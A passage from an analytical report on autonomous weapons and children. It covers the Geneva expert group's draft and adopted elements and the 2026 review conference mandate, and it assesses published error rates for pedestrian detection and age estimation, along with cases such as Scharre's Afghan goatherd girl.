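The Geneva draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This is closest to Amoroso and Tamburrini's idea, because the amount of control varies with the situation. But they wanted states to agree in advance on how it would vary, whereas the draft leaves that largely to whoever uses the weapon.

The version of the text that the GGE on LAWS had before it from 18 December 2025 begins by characterising a lethal autonomous weapon system, and the officer's drone fits that characterisation. A system still counts if a person sets the parameters of its targets or if someone can use it without killing anyone, so an army could not avoid the rules by pointing out that the drone targets trucks.

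The law of war binds states and people, not machines, and it applies whatever technology is used. Where no treaty covers a case, custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants. This rule repeats the Martens Clause of 1899, which Human Rights Watch relies on to argue that weapons outside meaningful human control are unacceptable.

The prohibitions mostly restate existing law. Nobody may use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate or causes unnecessary suffering, or aim one at civilians. A more useful clause prohibits using these weapons if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. An opponent of the village flight could argue that it breaks this rule because it lasts two hours over a street whose population changes with the school timetable. The officer's lawyer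 would answer that the blast radius is small and the target is always a gun truck. The clause sets no numerical limit that would settle the argument. The same part of the draft would stop states from making, buying or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully.

The draft then lists the measures through which states "should ensure" human judgement and control:

- a person in a responsible chain of command assesses the legal obligations and considers the ethics
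- users limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks
- the weapon cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention, for example by learning during the flight
- people can deactivate the weapon in time, or it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself, or both
- the weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Each of these measures could help the schoolchildren, but none guarantees them much protection. The officer did limit the duration to two hours. The deactivation measure contains an "and/or", so a drone that nobody can recall appears to comply as long as it destroys itself when its time is up. A gun truck is still a military object when a child is leaning on it, so limiting targets to military objects would not exclude it.

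Another part of the draft says that, from design onwards, states should review a weapon's legality, review it again after significant modifications, test the weapon in realistic simulations and train its operators. They should also reduce bias "as much as possible", including in datasets. This could mean checking whether the software has learned mainly from images of adults, but the draft doesn't name children or any other group that the data might leave out.

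They should also reduce automation bias. Since nobody approves an autonomous weapon's individual strikes, this bias would mostly affect earlier decisions, such as when an officer relies on a good test result from a different kind of terrain. It would also affect anyone supervising the weapon who assumes it has chosen correctly.

Finally, the draft keeps responsibility with people by requiring states to ensure that individuals are accountable and to investigate incidents that may involve violations. If the drone kills a child, the state would have to find out why, but a finding that the officer had followed the measures would probably protect him.

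The draft does not mention children or age. It protects a child only through the general rules for civilians and leaves child-specific measures to other proposals.

### What changed by September 2026

The experts finished their work in the final session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September. Human Rights Watch (2026) says it ended in the early hours of 5 September, while the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, gives 4 September. Both dates can be right because, according to a United Nations transcript, he proposed on the last afternoon to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device for working past a deadline without officially missing it.

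The experts adopted the elements by consensus. Statements at the preparatory meeting the following week show how far they differ from the December draft:

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Elements adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", which people may exercise directly or indirectly |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit | Prohibits their use | No such prohibition, according to Brazil |
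| Making and transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | States "shall refrain" from it | The chair removed this paragraph |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | Significant changes need human intervention | No such measure, according to France and Norway |
| Weapons that states have modified | States should review significant changes | No such measure, according to France and Ireland |
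| Ethics | Users should consider it | No reference, according to Ireland and Panama |
| Bias | States should reduce it | Still included, according to Norway |
| Responsibility | People cannot transfer it to machines | Still included, according to the ICRC |

Human Rights Watch called the report "significantly watered down". Germany called it an excellent result, given how far apart states had been. Both descriptions fit the table, since the experts agreed on a definition and on a need for human control but gave up much of the detail about what that control involves. The ICRC said the report restates general rules without turning them into guidance for people who develop and use the weapons. The chair did not mention children in his summary of the adopted elements.

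Several states also regretted that the text no longer referred to predictability, reliability and traceability. These terms mean that users can foresee what a weapon will do, depend on it and reconstruct afterwards why it did it. Ireland traced the references to the chair's draft of 5 June, so the experts had about three months to consider them. Brazil said that they had been in all the previous versions, but the December draft does not contain them, and Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported them missing in January.

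The chair removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons because the experts had chosen not to settle what kind of document they were writing. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. He left the subject to possible future negotiations.

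The limit on the system changing its own mission seems to have stayed in the text until almost the end. On the final afternoon, Türkiye was still recording its interpretation of a paragraph on mission parameters, but a week later France and Norway listed the subject among those missing. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), Belgium had already warned at the experts' March session against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

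### "Control and human judgment"

Delegations spent much of the last week on the new order of the words. In "human judgement and control", the word "human" describes both nouns, but in "control and human judgment" it may describe only the judgement, so a timer or an electronic boundary could provide the control.

Israel wanted the change because, its delegate said, presenting the two as a single concept invites people to read it as ongoing human control over the weapon. In Israel's view, people can exercise judgement through the weapon's design, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Portugal insisted that control must be inherently human. Greece and Canada preferred the old order but accepted the new one. Greece did so because the paragraph also made clear that people exercise the control.

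Bangladesh worried that the words "directly or indirectly" could let human involvement become "merely remote or procedural", and it pointed out that phrases such as "can limit" turn safeguards into options. The ICRC also opposed making the measures optional. It called them a minimum and pointed out that the text already leaves the details open and sets no maximum area or time. Canada disagreed, saying that the measures are neither existing nor cumulative obligations.

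One proposal would have required people to remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon was operating. Singapore objected that this is impossible in air defence, where a missile arrives within seconds. That is true of missiles, but a drone that circles over a village for two hours leaves plenty of time to intervene. A rule could exempt air defence and still require a working communications link over populated areas, as Amoroso and Tamburrini's approach would. The objection therefore shows only that one rule won't work for all weapons.

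The ICRC accepted part of the case for flexibility, agreeing that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. It said that people must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. This is a sensible standard, because the harm to schoolchildren depends on those effects and not on who operates the weapon. But someone who gives up direct control over the weapon can control its effects only by foreseeing them. In the same week, the experts weakened both safeguards by allowing indirect control and dropping the references to predictability.

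Under the December draft, a critic of the village flight had good arguments that the officer could not anticipate its effects and that he had no control once the drone was in the air. Under the adopted elements, the officer can reply that he had control through the boundary and time limit, and that he exercised judgement in deciding to launch. The critic can still appeal to the ordinary duty to take precautions, but the elements add little to that duty.

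### From the first talks to the review conference

The parties to the CCW agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons and held their first informal meeting in May 2014. Their 2016 review conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which began work the following year and agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019.

At the next review conference, in December 2021, 40 countries wanted new law, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). The parties gave the experts ten days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures. In 2023 they made the task more concrete by asking the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over the next three years to work on those elements.

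Meanwhile, support for a treaty grew. At the September 2025 session, 42 states asked to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). By August 2026, more than 70 had said they were ready to do so, including 66 of the 128 CCW parties (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). In October, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee vote. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

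Because the group decides by consensus, a majority has little power. In September, Russia again opposed new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. The United States asked for a mandate of several years, with more meetings each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. Austria's delegate had already said that another mandate to deliberate would not resolve what the experts had left open.

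### The week in November

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama came to the review conference with a proposal to negotiate a treaty. They wanted to finish within a year, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing the Guardian.

The United States proposed a five-year period. Antena 3 reports that it was for settling a mandate, while Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*, an aggregated news report, says it was for negotiations. The second version fits better with what the American delegate had asked for in September. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, rejected the proposal and said that states could negotiate a treaty in 15 months. The American delegate was right that technical questions take time, but the experts had already spent 30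 days on the text, and Norway had suggested that specialists could meet alongside the negotiations.

Russia obstructed the conference more directly. On the first day it objected to observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, and the delegates had to continue informally, according to Head Topics. On Thursday it demanded changes to parts of the draft report that had nothing to do with autonomous weapons. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was not acting in good faith, but that the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept. The diplomats were unnamed and on the other side of the argument, but the result supports at least part of their account, because the disputes over procedure prevented the conference from formally reviewing the convention. On the last day, Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president to protest the exclusion of states that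 are not parties to the convention.

### Where France and Germany stood

Press accounts of France's and Germany's positions conflict. A report relayed by Antena 3 says that France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye were among the powers that opposed a new binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement, but it also says that European states supported a new protocol or were open to one. Head Topics reports that France was seeking a mix of binding and non-binding rules.

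France and Germany's own statements from September are a better guide. France said the next mandate could be to negotiate an instrument, and that it was ready to work on any mandate that could win consensus. Germany looked forward to "advancing and deepening" work on a meaningful instrument, but didn't say whether it should be binding or whether negotiations should start. The two countries had also written a paper with Belgium and Singapore that set out possible ways forward, including negotiations.

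So France was open to negotiating but had not committed to a purely binding result, which matches the report of a mixture. Germany was noncommittal. Unlike Türkiye days before, neither spoke against a binding treaty at that meeting, so calling them opponents overstates what they said. One or both may have taken a harder line in private in November.

### "Elaborate", not "negotiate"

The conference reached agreement shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November. Under its mandate, as reported by Antena 3, states are to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument on autonomous weapons. The experts have 2027 and 2028 to do it. The instrument is to address how the law of war applies to these weapons and how states should implement it, and the group may also propose other measures. The group's recommendation on the instrument's legal status, for instance as a binding protocol to the CCW, is due in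 2028, according to Anews.

Some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate", the conference president, Julien Thoni, told reporters. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, following the French-language broadcaster RTS, says it was replaced with "develop", but "elaborate" is better supported. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) uses "elaborate", as did the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, in remarks quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). "Develop" is probably just a different translation.

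In 2021 the parties were to elaborate "possible measures", and now they are to elaborate an instrument. That is a real step, though a small one for five years. Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding treaty is still possible. Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Russia gave up little, because the group will continue to decide by consensus, which lets Russia block a binding protocol in 2028 as well.

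States have agreed on binding rules under the convention before, including a protocol on unexploded munitions in 2003. If they cannot do so again, supporters of a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as states did with anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the UN General Assembly.

Singapore warned in September that a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most advanced autonomous weapons stayed outside it. The mine ban supports this warning, because Russia and the United States never joined it and Russia has laid mines across Ukraine. A treaty would still bind the armies of the states that did join, and it could set a definite limit on how long their drones may circle over a village. The elements adopted in Geneva leave that limit to each army, so they would have to bring in many more states than a treaty would to protect as many children.

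## Can a machine tell that a child is present?

A drone that searches only for gun trucks will attack one even when schoolchildren are walking past. Engineers could add software that detects people and estimates their ages, so that the drone turns away from children. An army could use similar software to stop its weapons from firing at anyone who looks under sixteen. How well either safeguard works depends on how often the software misses a child or mistakes one for an adult.

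### From an image to an age

The first of the software's two tasks is to find people in the image. A detector draws a box around each figure that might be a person and gives the box a confidence score, and the system ignores every box that scores below a threshold. If engineers lower the threshold, the detector finds more people but also labels more dogs and bushes as people.

A second program then estimates the age of the person in each box. If the face is clear, the program can use the skin and the shape of the features. If not, it has to use the body, for example height, the size of the head relative to the body, or the way the person walks. It may give an age in years or only "child" or "adult".

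Errors in the two programs can endanger children in different ways. If the detector misses a girl beside a truck, a weapon that targets trucks will attack without taking her into account. A weapon that targets people will not aim at a boy it has failed to detect, but it may still kill him when it attacks the man next to him. If the detector finds a boy but the second program classifies him as an adult, a weapon that targets armed people will not hold fire because of his age.

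### How often detectors miss children

Much of the evidence on detection comes from research on self-driving cars. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight widely studied pedestrian detectors on 8,311 street images from vehicle-mounted cameras. Two people independently labelled each pedestrian as a child or an adult, and a third settled their disagreements. A pedestrian counted as detected if the box the detector drew overlapped the correct box by more than half.

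On average, the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of the children and 23.8 per cent of the adults. At night the figures rose to 63.2 and 37.7 per cent, though the night images contain only about 70 children. Li and colleagues ran the eight detectors on four collections of images, and in 30 of the 32 combinations the detector missed significantly more children than adults. Skin colour made almost no difference on average.

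Individual detectors varied widely around these averages. Faster RCNN missed 26 per cent of the children and 5 per cent of the adults, while the weakest detector, PRNet, missed 61 and 45 per cent. Faster RCNN missed far fewer children than PRNet, but its miss rate for children was five times its rate for adults, compared with 1.4 times for PRNet. Better detectors seem to have helped adults more than children. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found a similar pattern among 33 older methods. Of these, 27 missed children more often than adults, including all 24 of the most accurate. On average, the miss rate for children was 1.3 times the adult rate across all 33 methods and 1.4 times across the best 24.

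Li and colleagues suspect that size is the reason, because a small figure gives the software less information. Their test was also fairly easy, since they counted only pedestrians in ordinary traffic who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible. But their eight detectors are several years old, and newer ones may well miss fewer children.

A more recent test used a thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light. In *LTV-YOLO*, Jirjees, Ikram and colleagues (2026) collected about 10,000 thermal images of streets, some in falling snow. Half of the people in the images were children. Four standard detectors scored between 81 and 85 per cent on the young pedestrians in these images, compared with 96 to 98 per cent on a public collection of night-time street scenes. A detector that the team designed for small and partly hidden figures scored 91 per cent on the same young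 pedestrians.

These scores suggest that a detector can do very well on a standard test and clearly worse where there are many children, and that engineers can recover some of the loss if they design for it. The drop from 96 to 85 per cent does not measure a gap between children and adults, because the two collections differ in more than the pedestrians' ages. The scores also combine people found with false alarms, so 91 per cent does not mean that the detector found 91 per cent of the children.

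The new detector is also small enough for a drone. It processed 75 images a second on a computer from Nvidia's Jetson Orin line, which includes the cheaper model in the wreckage at Zaporizhzhia. But it only detects people and does not estimate their ages.

### Distance, angle, heat and cover

The thermal camera that Jirjees and colleagues used produces an image 640 pixels wide and has a 24-degree field of view. If that angle is measured across the width of the image, a 1.2-metre child standing 36 metres away appears about 50 pixels tall, the smallest height Li and colleagues accepted. At 100 metres the child appears 18 pixels tall and a 1.75-metre adult 26. Jirjees's team also shrank each image to 140 pixels across before running the detector, to make the software faster. That would leave the child at 100 metres about four pixels tall.

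A longer lens makes a child larger in the image but narrows the view. A drone that zooms in on a truck gets a better picture of a person leaning on it but may lose sight of children coming round the corner.

Li and colleagues used images from cameras on vehicles, as did Jirjees and colleagues for their own collection. Such cameras record people from the side. A drone's camera directly above a street shows mostly heads and shoulders, which hides height, the most obvious difference between a child and an adult. A slanting view still shows some of a person's height, but the software has to convert pixels into centimetres, and for that it needs the distance to the person. If it overestimates the distance by 10 per cent, it will measure someone 1.60 metres tall as 1.76 metres.

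Thermal cameras work in the dark, when ordinary detectors miss the most children, but they don't record the colour and texture that ordinary cameras do, so the image is mostly an outline. Jirjees and colleagues add that young pedestrians can stand out less from their background in thermal images, and that sun-warmed asphalt, engine blocks and reflections from metal can cause false alarms. A girl standing next to a truck with its engine running would be hard to pick out in a thermal image.

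Clothing interferes with estimating age more than with detecting a person. A scarf covers the face, and a man's uniform jacket makes a boy's shoulders look broader. A long coat can hide the body's proportions and how the legs move.

An obstacle that hides part of an adult usually hides more of a child. A wall one metre high conceals most of a six-year-old and a little over half of a man. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) examines how posture and hidden joints make pedestrian detection unequal, and notes that earlier work on partly hidden pedestrians aimed at overall accuracy and paid little attention to fairness. Li and colleagues excluded partly hidden pedestrians, so their miss rates probably understate how many children a detector would miss on a street full of parked cars, let alone rubble.

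### Estimating age from a face

The most thorough public tests of age estimation come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American government's measurement agency. According to NIST, the best software in 2014 was wrong by 4.3 years on average and placed 67 per cent of people within five years of their real age.

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports NIST's newer tests. The August 2025 update covers 33 algorithms and uses millions of official photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. On the visa photographs from the 2014 test, the lowest average error in estimating age has fallen to 3.1 years.

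NIST measures how often a minor passes for an adult, which an average error does not show. It uses a rule that some shops follow when selling alcohol. Anyone who looks 25 or older may buy it, and anyone who looks younger has to prove their age. The table gives the share of people at each real age whom two of the algorithms judged to be at or above the threshold. With a threshold of 25, Idemia's algorithm did best on 17-year-olds and Hangzhuo AIlu's did worst.

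| Real age | Idemia, threshold 25 | Idemia, threshold 28 | Hangzhuo AIlu, threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 24.6% |
| 16 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 1.9% | 0.7% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 3.0% | 0.9% | 59.0% |
| 20 | 10.2% | 3.3% | 71.7% |

An army that bought age-estimation software without testing it could get a product that mistakes half of all 17-year-olds for people of 25 or over. Which product is best depends on the measure. In August 2025, Biometric Update's *Latest NIST age estimation test shows gains by Cognitec, Idemia, Innovatrics, Yoti* reported that software from the British company Yoti had the smallest average error for ages 13 to 16, but Idemia's let fewer 17-year-olds pass an age check.

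The best results have changed little since then. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that, after NIST's update of 15 May 2026, the lowest false positive rate with a threshold of 25 was 1.7 per cent, plus or minus one point. The article does not give the ages of the people concerned, so the 1.7 per cent rate may or may not be an improvement on Idemia's 1.9 per cent.

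Some algorithms fail much more often for people from certain regions. One early product from the Lithuanian company Neurotechnology estimated that 84 per cent of 17-year-old boys born in West Africa were 25 or over, compared with 6 per cent of those born in Eastern Europe. Idemia's figures were 3 per cent and zero. In most cases, 17-year-old girls were judged to be 25 or over more often than boys of the same age. NIST's comparison covers six regions of birth in Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe but not Latin America, so it cannot show how well the software would work on the teenagers whom armed groups recruit in Colombia.

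### Why a checkpoint is easier than a battlefield

These results are for people who stood still and looked into a nearby camera. Border officers take photographs in a hurry with cheap webcams, often with the person's head turned or bright light behind it. On those images, the average error of an algorithm from the American company Jumio rose from 3.4 to 5.6 years for people aged 18 to 24. The error of Idemia's algorithm stayed almost the same, so good software can work nearly as well with a mediocre picture. But the border photographs still average 38 pixels between the eyes, and a drone could match that only from a short distance.

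A drone with a sharp camera, producing an image 3,840 pixels wide with the same 24-degree view as the thermal camera, would get at least 38 pixels between an adult's eyes only up to about 15 metres away. A powerful zoom lens that narrows the view to two degrees would extend that range to about 180 metres, but the image would cover a strip just six metres wide and the person would have to be facing the drone. NIST has begun to report how errors in age estimates vary with the number of pixels between the eyes, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. This will help anyone estimate performance at a distance, although the photographs used are police mugshots.

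A drone has an advantage over a border officer's webcam because it can film a person for minutes. NIST tested several algorithms on a 60-second phone video of one of its own researchers. Their age estimates varied from frame to frame even when he kept nearly still, and varied more when he talked, smiled or frowned. Averaging the estimates across frames would remove much of this noise. But if the software needed only one adult-looking frame to classify someone as an adult, a longer video would give it more chances to misclassify a child.

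Averaging does not correct the error for people who consistently look older than they are. NIST also ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took over more than two decades, with almost the same pose and framing. They usually overestimated his age, often by around five years, and several did so throughout the period. The algorithms would mistake a sixteen-year-old boy with a similar face for an adult in nearly every frame.

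The ICRC adds that any autonomous weapon is less reliable in war than in peacetime, because an enemy may hack it or feed it false signals, and because it may interact with other weapons in unforeseen ways. Smoke and dust would also spoil the image, and people under fire crouch, crawl or lie flat, unlike pedestrians in traffic or travellers at a border.

None of these tests measured whether a weapon recognises children, though an army may have run such a test without publishing it. For now the figures from streets and immigration offices are useful mainly as a warning, because the average detector missed more than two in five children and a weapon's software would face harder conditions.

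### When the face is out of view

Without a usable image of the face, the software has to estimate age from the body. This works best for small children. A five-year-old is far shorter than almost any adult, has a large head for her body and takes short steps. By the mid-teens most of these differences have gone. Many girls of 15 and boys of 17 have almost reached their adult height, and plenty of adults are shorter than they are.

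Analyzing gait, the way a person walks, requires several seconds of clear video. Gait also changes with what the person is doing. A boy walks differently when he is carrying a crate of ammunition, and his gait can't be analyzed when he is lying behind a wall.

Older teenagers are therefore the hardest minors to recognise from the body as well as from the face. The best facial algorithm wrongly passed 17-year-olds 19 times as often as 14-year-olds. Older teenagers are also the minors most likely to be carrying rifles.

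### How the data turn boys into men

Software learns the difference between a child and an adult from labelled examples, so it also learns the labellers' mistakes. NIST had birth dates for the people in its photographs, but Li and colleagues' labellers had to judge age from each pedestrian's appearance. Jirjees and colleagues' labellers also relied on appearance, using height, body proportions and clothing.

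Li and colleagues found that their two labellers agreed almost perfectly about age. But two people can easily both mistake a tall boy of sixteen for a man, and he is then labelled as an adult in the data. Software trained on such data learns to classify people who look like him as adults, and a test that uses similar labels counts that answer as correct. An engineer could report excellent results without knowing that the software gets older boys wrong.

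The American label "military-age male", which has no fixed minimum age, could have the same effect on a larger scale. If an army trained its software on years of drone video in which analysts had applied this label, the software would learn to apply it as they did. If the software then used the label as its category for adults, it would classify a 14-year-old boy as an adult when he looked like boys the analysts had labelled.

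The label also combines two judgements, one about age and one about threat. Analysts may be more inclined to apply it to a teenager who carries a rifle or rides with men. The software could then treat the rifle or the presence of men as a sign of adulthood. This would do most harm to recruited children, because they carry rifles and travel with men. This is a prediction about how such training would go wrong, not a documented fault in a particular weapon. To guard against it, the army would have to train and test the software with people of known age.

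Children are also rare in ordinary collections of street images. Li and colleagues labelled the ages of 20,115 pedestrians, of whom 591 were children. A program that called everyone an adult would be correct for about 97 per cent of them. Jirjees and colleagues say that existing collections contain too few children and adolescents, especially in thermal and night-time images, and seldom record age. Adding more images of children would help, but images of European or North American schoolchildren would not do much to help software recognise a boy in a rebel uniform as a child.

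### Children indoors and inside vehicles

A better detector cannot find a child behind a wall. Provost and Wijenayake assume in their birthday party example that infrared images show eight people inside a house. An ordinary thermal camera measures the heat of the surfaces facing it, so it might show people through an open door or as warm patches on thin canvas, but not through brick or a closed window. The steel side of an armoured carrier also hides the passengers.

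An attacker has to use other information to infer that such children are present. Earlier video may show a woman taking two children into the house, or an informant may report that a commander has his family with him. A school timetable is enough to predict who will be in a classroom at ten in the morning. Before its 2019 strike, the Colombian military reportedly had intelligence suggesting that children were present.

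Without such information, attackers can still estimate how likely it is that a building is free of children. Suppose that four in ten people in a town are under 18 and that five residents, chosen at random, are in a house. The chance that none of them is a child is about 8 per cent. In reality, children live with their families and few live in barracks, so an attacker who knows how people use the building can make a better estimate. The calculation is still a useful check on the assumption that a house is empty because it looks empty.

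Inference about whether children are present mostly happens before launch. An autonomous drone with no radio link has only the information its users loaded and whatever its sensors pick up on the way. If children take shelter in a cellar after launch and out of the camera's view, the drone won't detect them and its user won't find out. A person watching several video feeds might at least see them run in.

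### A thousand people

An officer cannot work out from the recognition rate alone how many children the software will mistake for adults, because that also depends on how many children it scans. Suppose a system scans 1,000 people, of whom 300 are children. It recognises 90 per cent of the children and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults as children. It therefore mistakes 30 children for adults and flags 35 of the 700 adults. Of the 695 people it clears as adults, 30, or 4.3 per cent, are children.

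The table shows what happens if recognition falls to 60 per cent, or if the place has fewer children. The false-alarm rate among adults stays at 5 per cent throughout.

| Children among 1,000 people | Share of children recognised | People cleared as adults | Children among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 90% | 695 | 30 (4.3%) |
| 300 | 60% | 785 | 120 (15.3%) |
| 50 | 90% | about 908 | 5 (0.55%) |

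These rates are invented, but the pattern would hold for real ones. The same software is almost eight times as risky in the town with 300 children as in the place with 50. Its overall accuracy hardly shows this difference, because it judges 93.5 per cent of people correctly in the town and 94.8 per cent in the other place. If a manufacturer tests the software around a military base and an army then uses it over a town, the test will make it look much safer than it is over the town.

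The calculation also assumes that the detector finds everyone. If it missed 26 per cent of the children, as Faster RCNN did in daylight and darkness combined, the second program would never assess 78 of the 300. It would recognise 90 per cent of the other 222 as children and mistake 22 for adults. In total, 100 of the 300 children would get no protection from the software.

Even that may be optimistic, because the two programs tend to make mistakes on different children. The detector mainly misses small children, whom the second program would have recognised most easily. The detector does find tall teenagers, but the second program is more likely to misjudge their ages than those of smaller children.

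Identifying someone as an adult does not make them a lawful target. Lawful use of the weapon would also require grounds for treating the person as a fighter, and whether a machine can judge someone's conduct is a separate question.

### Holding fire on anyone who might be a child

Supporters of autonomous weapons can reply that engineers do not have to accept error rates like these, because they could set the threshold so that the weapon holds fire on anyone who might be under 18. As Arkin argues, a machine has no life to protect, so it could be this cautious under fire, when soldiers may not be able to.

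Setting the age threshold well above 18 works when the photographs are good. Idemia's algorithm misjudged only 1.9 per cent of 17-year-olds as 25 or over, and raising the threshold to 28 cut the figure to 0.7 per cent. A human guard at a checkpoint is unlikely to apply a rule so consistently for hours.

A threshold high enough to protect children would also spare many young adult fighters. Suppose an armed group has 20 fighters aged 17, 40 aged 18 and 40 aged 20. With the threshold at 25, a weapon using Idemia's algorithm would probably spare all or nearly all of the 17-year-olds, but it would also spare about 75 of the 80 adults. With the threshold at 28, it would spare about 78 of them. Few commanders would want a weapon that spared more than nine in ten of the enemy's adult fighters.

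This drawback is smaller when the enemy is older. If a group had equal numbers of people at every age from 18 to 71, the same algorithm would judge only 14 per cent of them to be under 25 and 19 per cent to be under 28. But many armed groups rely on the young, which is why children in their ranks are a concern.

Whether an army should accept the military disadvantage of holding fire also depends on the law. If Pack is right, a 17-year-old fighter is as lawful a target as a 20-year-old, and an army that spares him gives up an advantage the law allows. If Provost is right, the army has to look for a less harmful method before it kills him, and a weapon that holds fire gives it time to do so.

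Caution is easier to justify for bystanders, and technically simpler. The woman in the water queue is a civilian just as the girl beside her is, so a weapon that targets trucks does not need to estimate anyone's age. It could hold fire whenever it detects a person within range of the blast. The second program, which has trouble with teenagers, would then be unnecessary. The army would lose the chance to hit trucks with people near them, including many surrounded only by fighters. Children whom the detector missed would still be in danger.

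The weapon also needs a rule for images from which nobody could estimate a person's age. If it treats the person as a possible child, it will hold fire on most people seen from above or far away and, once the enemy works out the rule, on every fighter who covers his face. If it treats the person as an adult until something shows otherwise, it can attack as often as the army likes, but it will classify a boy with a scarf over his face as a man. The army has to choose between these rules before launch, and at the distances from which most drones watch people, that choice would affect more children than another year of improving the software.

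## Can a machine judge what a child is doing?

Even if software correctly identifies a boy as twelve years old, whether anyone may attack him depends on what he is doing. He may be playing, or taking a direct part in the fighting by shooting or by guiding others who shoot. He may have been fighting a minute ago and now be trying to surrender, or he may be lying wounded.

The boy may also have been forced to fight. Under the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, even civilians who are forced to fight may lose their protection, so his abduction by a commander matters more to a soldier's conscience than to the legal test.

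The ICRC expects attackers to assess a person's status, conduct, intent and causal role. A camera records only conduct, and perhaps a uniform that hints at status, so an observer has to infer the rest.

### Two children with toy guns

*Losing Humanity*, a report Human Rights Watch announced in *Ban Killer Robots* (2012), describes a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. According to the report, a soldier would probably recognise that she was afraid and the children were playing, and hold his fire. A fully autonomous weapon might detect only a person running towards it and two armed people.

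Part of the problem is telling a toy gun from a rifle, and a sharper camera would help with that. Children playing soldiers also behave in recognizable ways. They pretend to fall down dead and then get up again, and they swing a plastic gun more freely than anyone could swing a four-kilogram rifle. Software could learn these signs, so this is probably the easiest of the cases here for a machine.

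Soldiers also misjudge what children are doing. CNA (2018), an American research organisation that studies military operations, describes a case in Afghanistan in which someone on the coalition side mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons. Coalition forces came under attack every day in that area.

### The girl with two goats

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The introduction to his book *Army of None* (2018) describes a morning in spring 2004, when his sniper team was hiding behind rocks on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan. A farmer had already spotted them. A girl of five or six then came up from the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the team, often glancing at them. They heard chirping and thought she was whistling to her goats. Taliban fighters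 arrived soon after she left.

Only later did the team realise that the chirping had come from a radio. The girl had been reporting their position.

Back at the safe house, the soldiers discussed what they would do if it happened again. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, Scharre said they might stop a civilian and search for a radio, so they would know how much time they had. Nobody suggested shooting the girl. Scharre believes shooting her would have been legal but wrong.

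The legal half of his claim is less certain than he makes it sound. Telling fighters where to find a patrol so that they can attack it is probably direct participation. But while she was circling, the team's only evidence was her route, her glances and a sound they had misunderstood. They suspected her, but a curious goatherd might have behaved the same way. His claim is strongest when it includes what the team learned afterwards.

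Scharre also writes that a machine programmed to kill lawful enemy combatants would have attacked her. This would be true only if the machine could recognize that she was a lookout. A cruder weapon that searched for rifles would not have targeted her. Better recognition would therefore have put this child in more danger, unless someone had also programmed the weapon to spare her.

### The recruit who runs

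The third case is hypothetical and draws on Provost's argument about children who leave a fight. An armed group has abducted a fifteen-year-old boy and given him a rifle. During a firefight he turns and runs, still holding it. He may be deserting, fetching ammunition or moving to better cover. He may have kept the rifle because his commander beats boys who lose theirs.

Provost would treat the boy as having withdrawn, while on Pack's reading soldiers may shoot him as they may any retreating adult. The two could agree about everything in a video of him and still disagree about whether the soldiers may fire.

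### What simple rules would do

A weapon's designers might try to avoid these inferences with a rule based on something a sensor can measure. The table shows the results if a weapon attacks anyone who appears armed, or anyone who approaches.

| Case | What sensors could record | What someone has to infer | Result of "armed" | Result of "approaching" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy guns | Two small figures with gun-shaped objects, and an adult running and shouting | The guns are toys, and the mother wants to end a game | Attack on the children | Attack on the mother |
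| Lookout | A small figure with two animals, a slow loop, glances, chirping | The chirping is a radio, and she is reporting the team's position | No attack | No attack unless her loop brings her closer |
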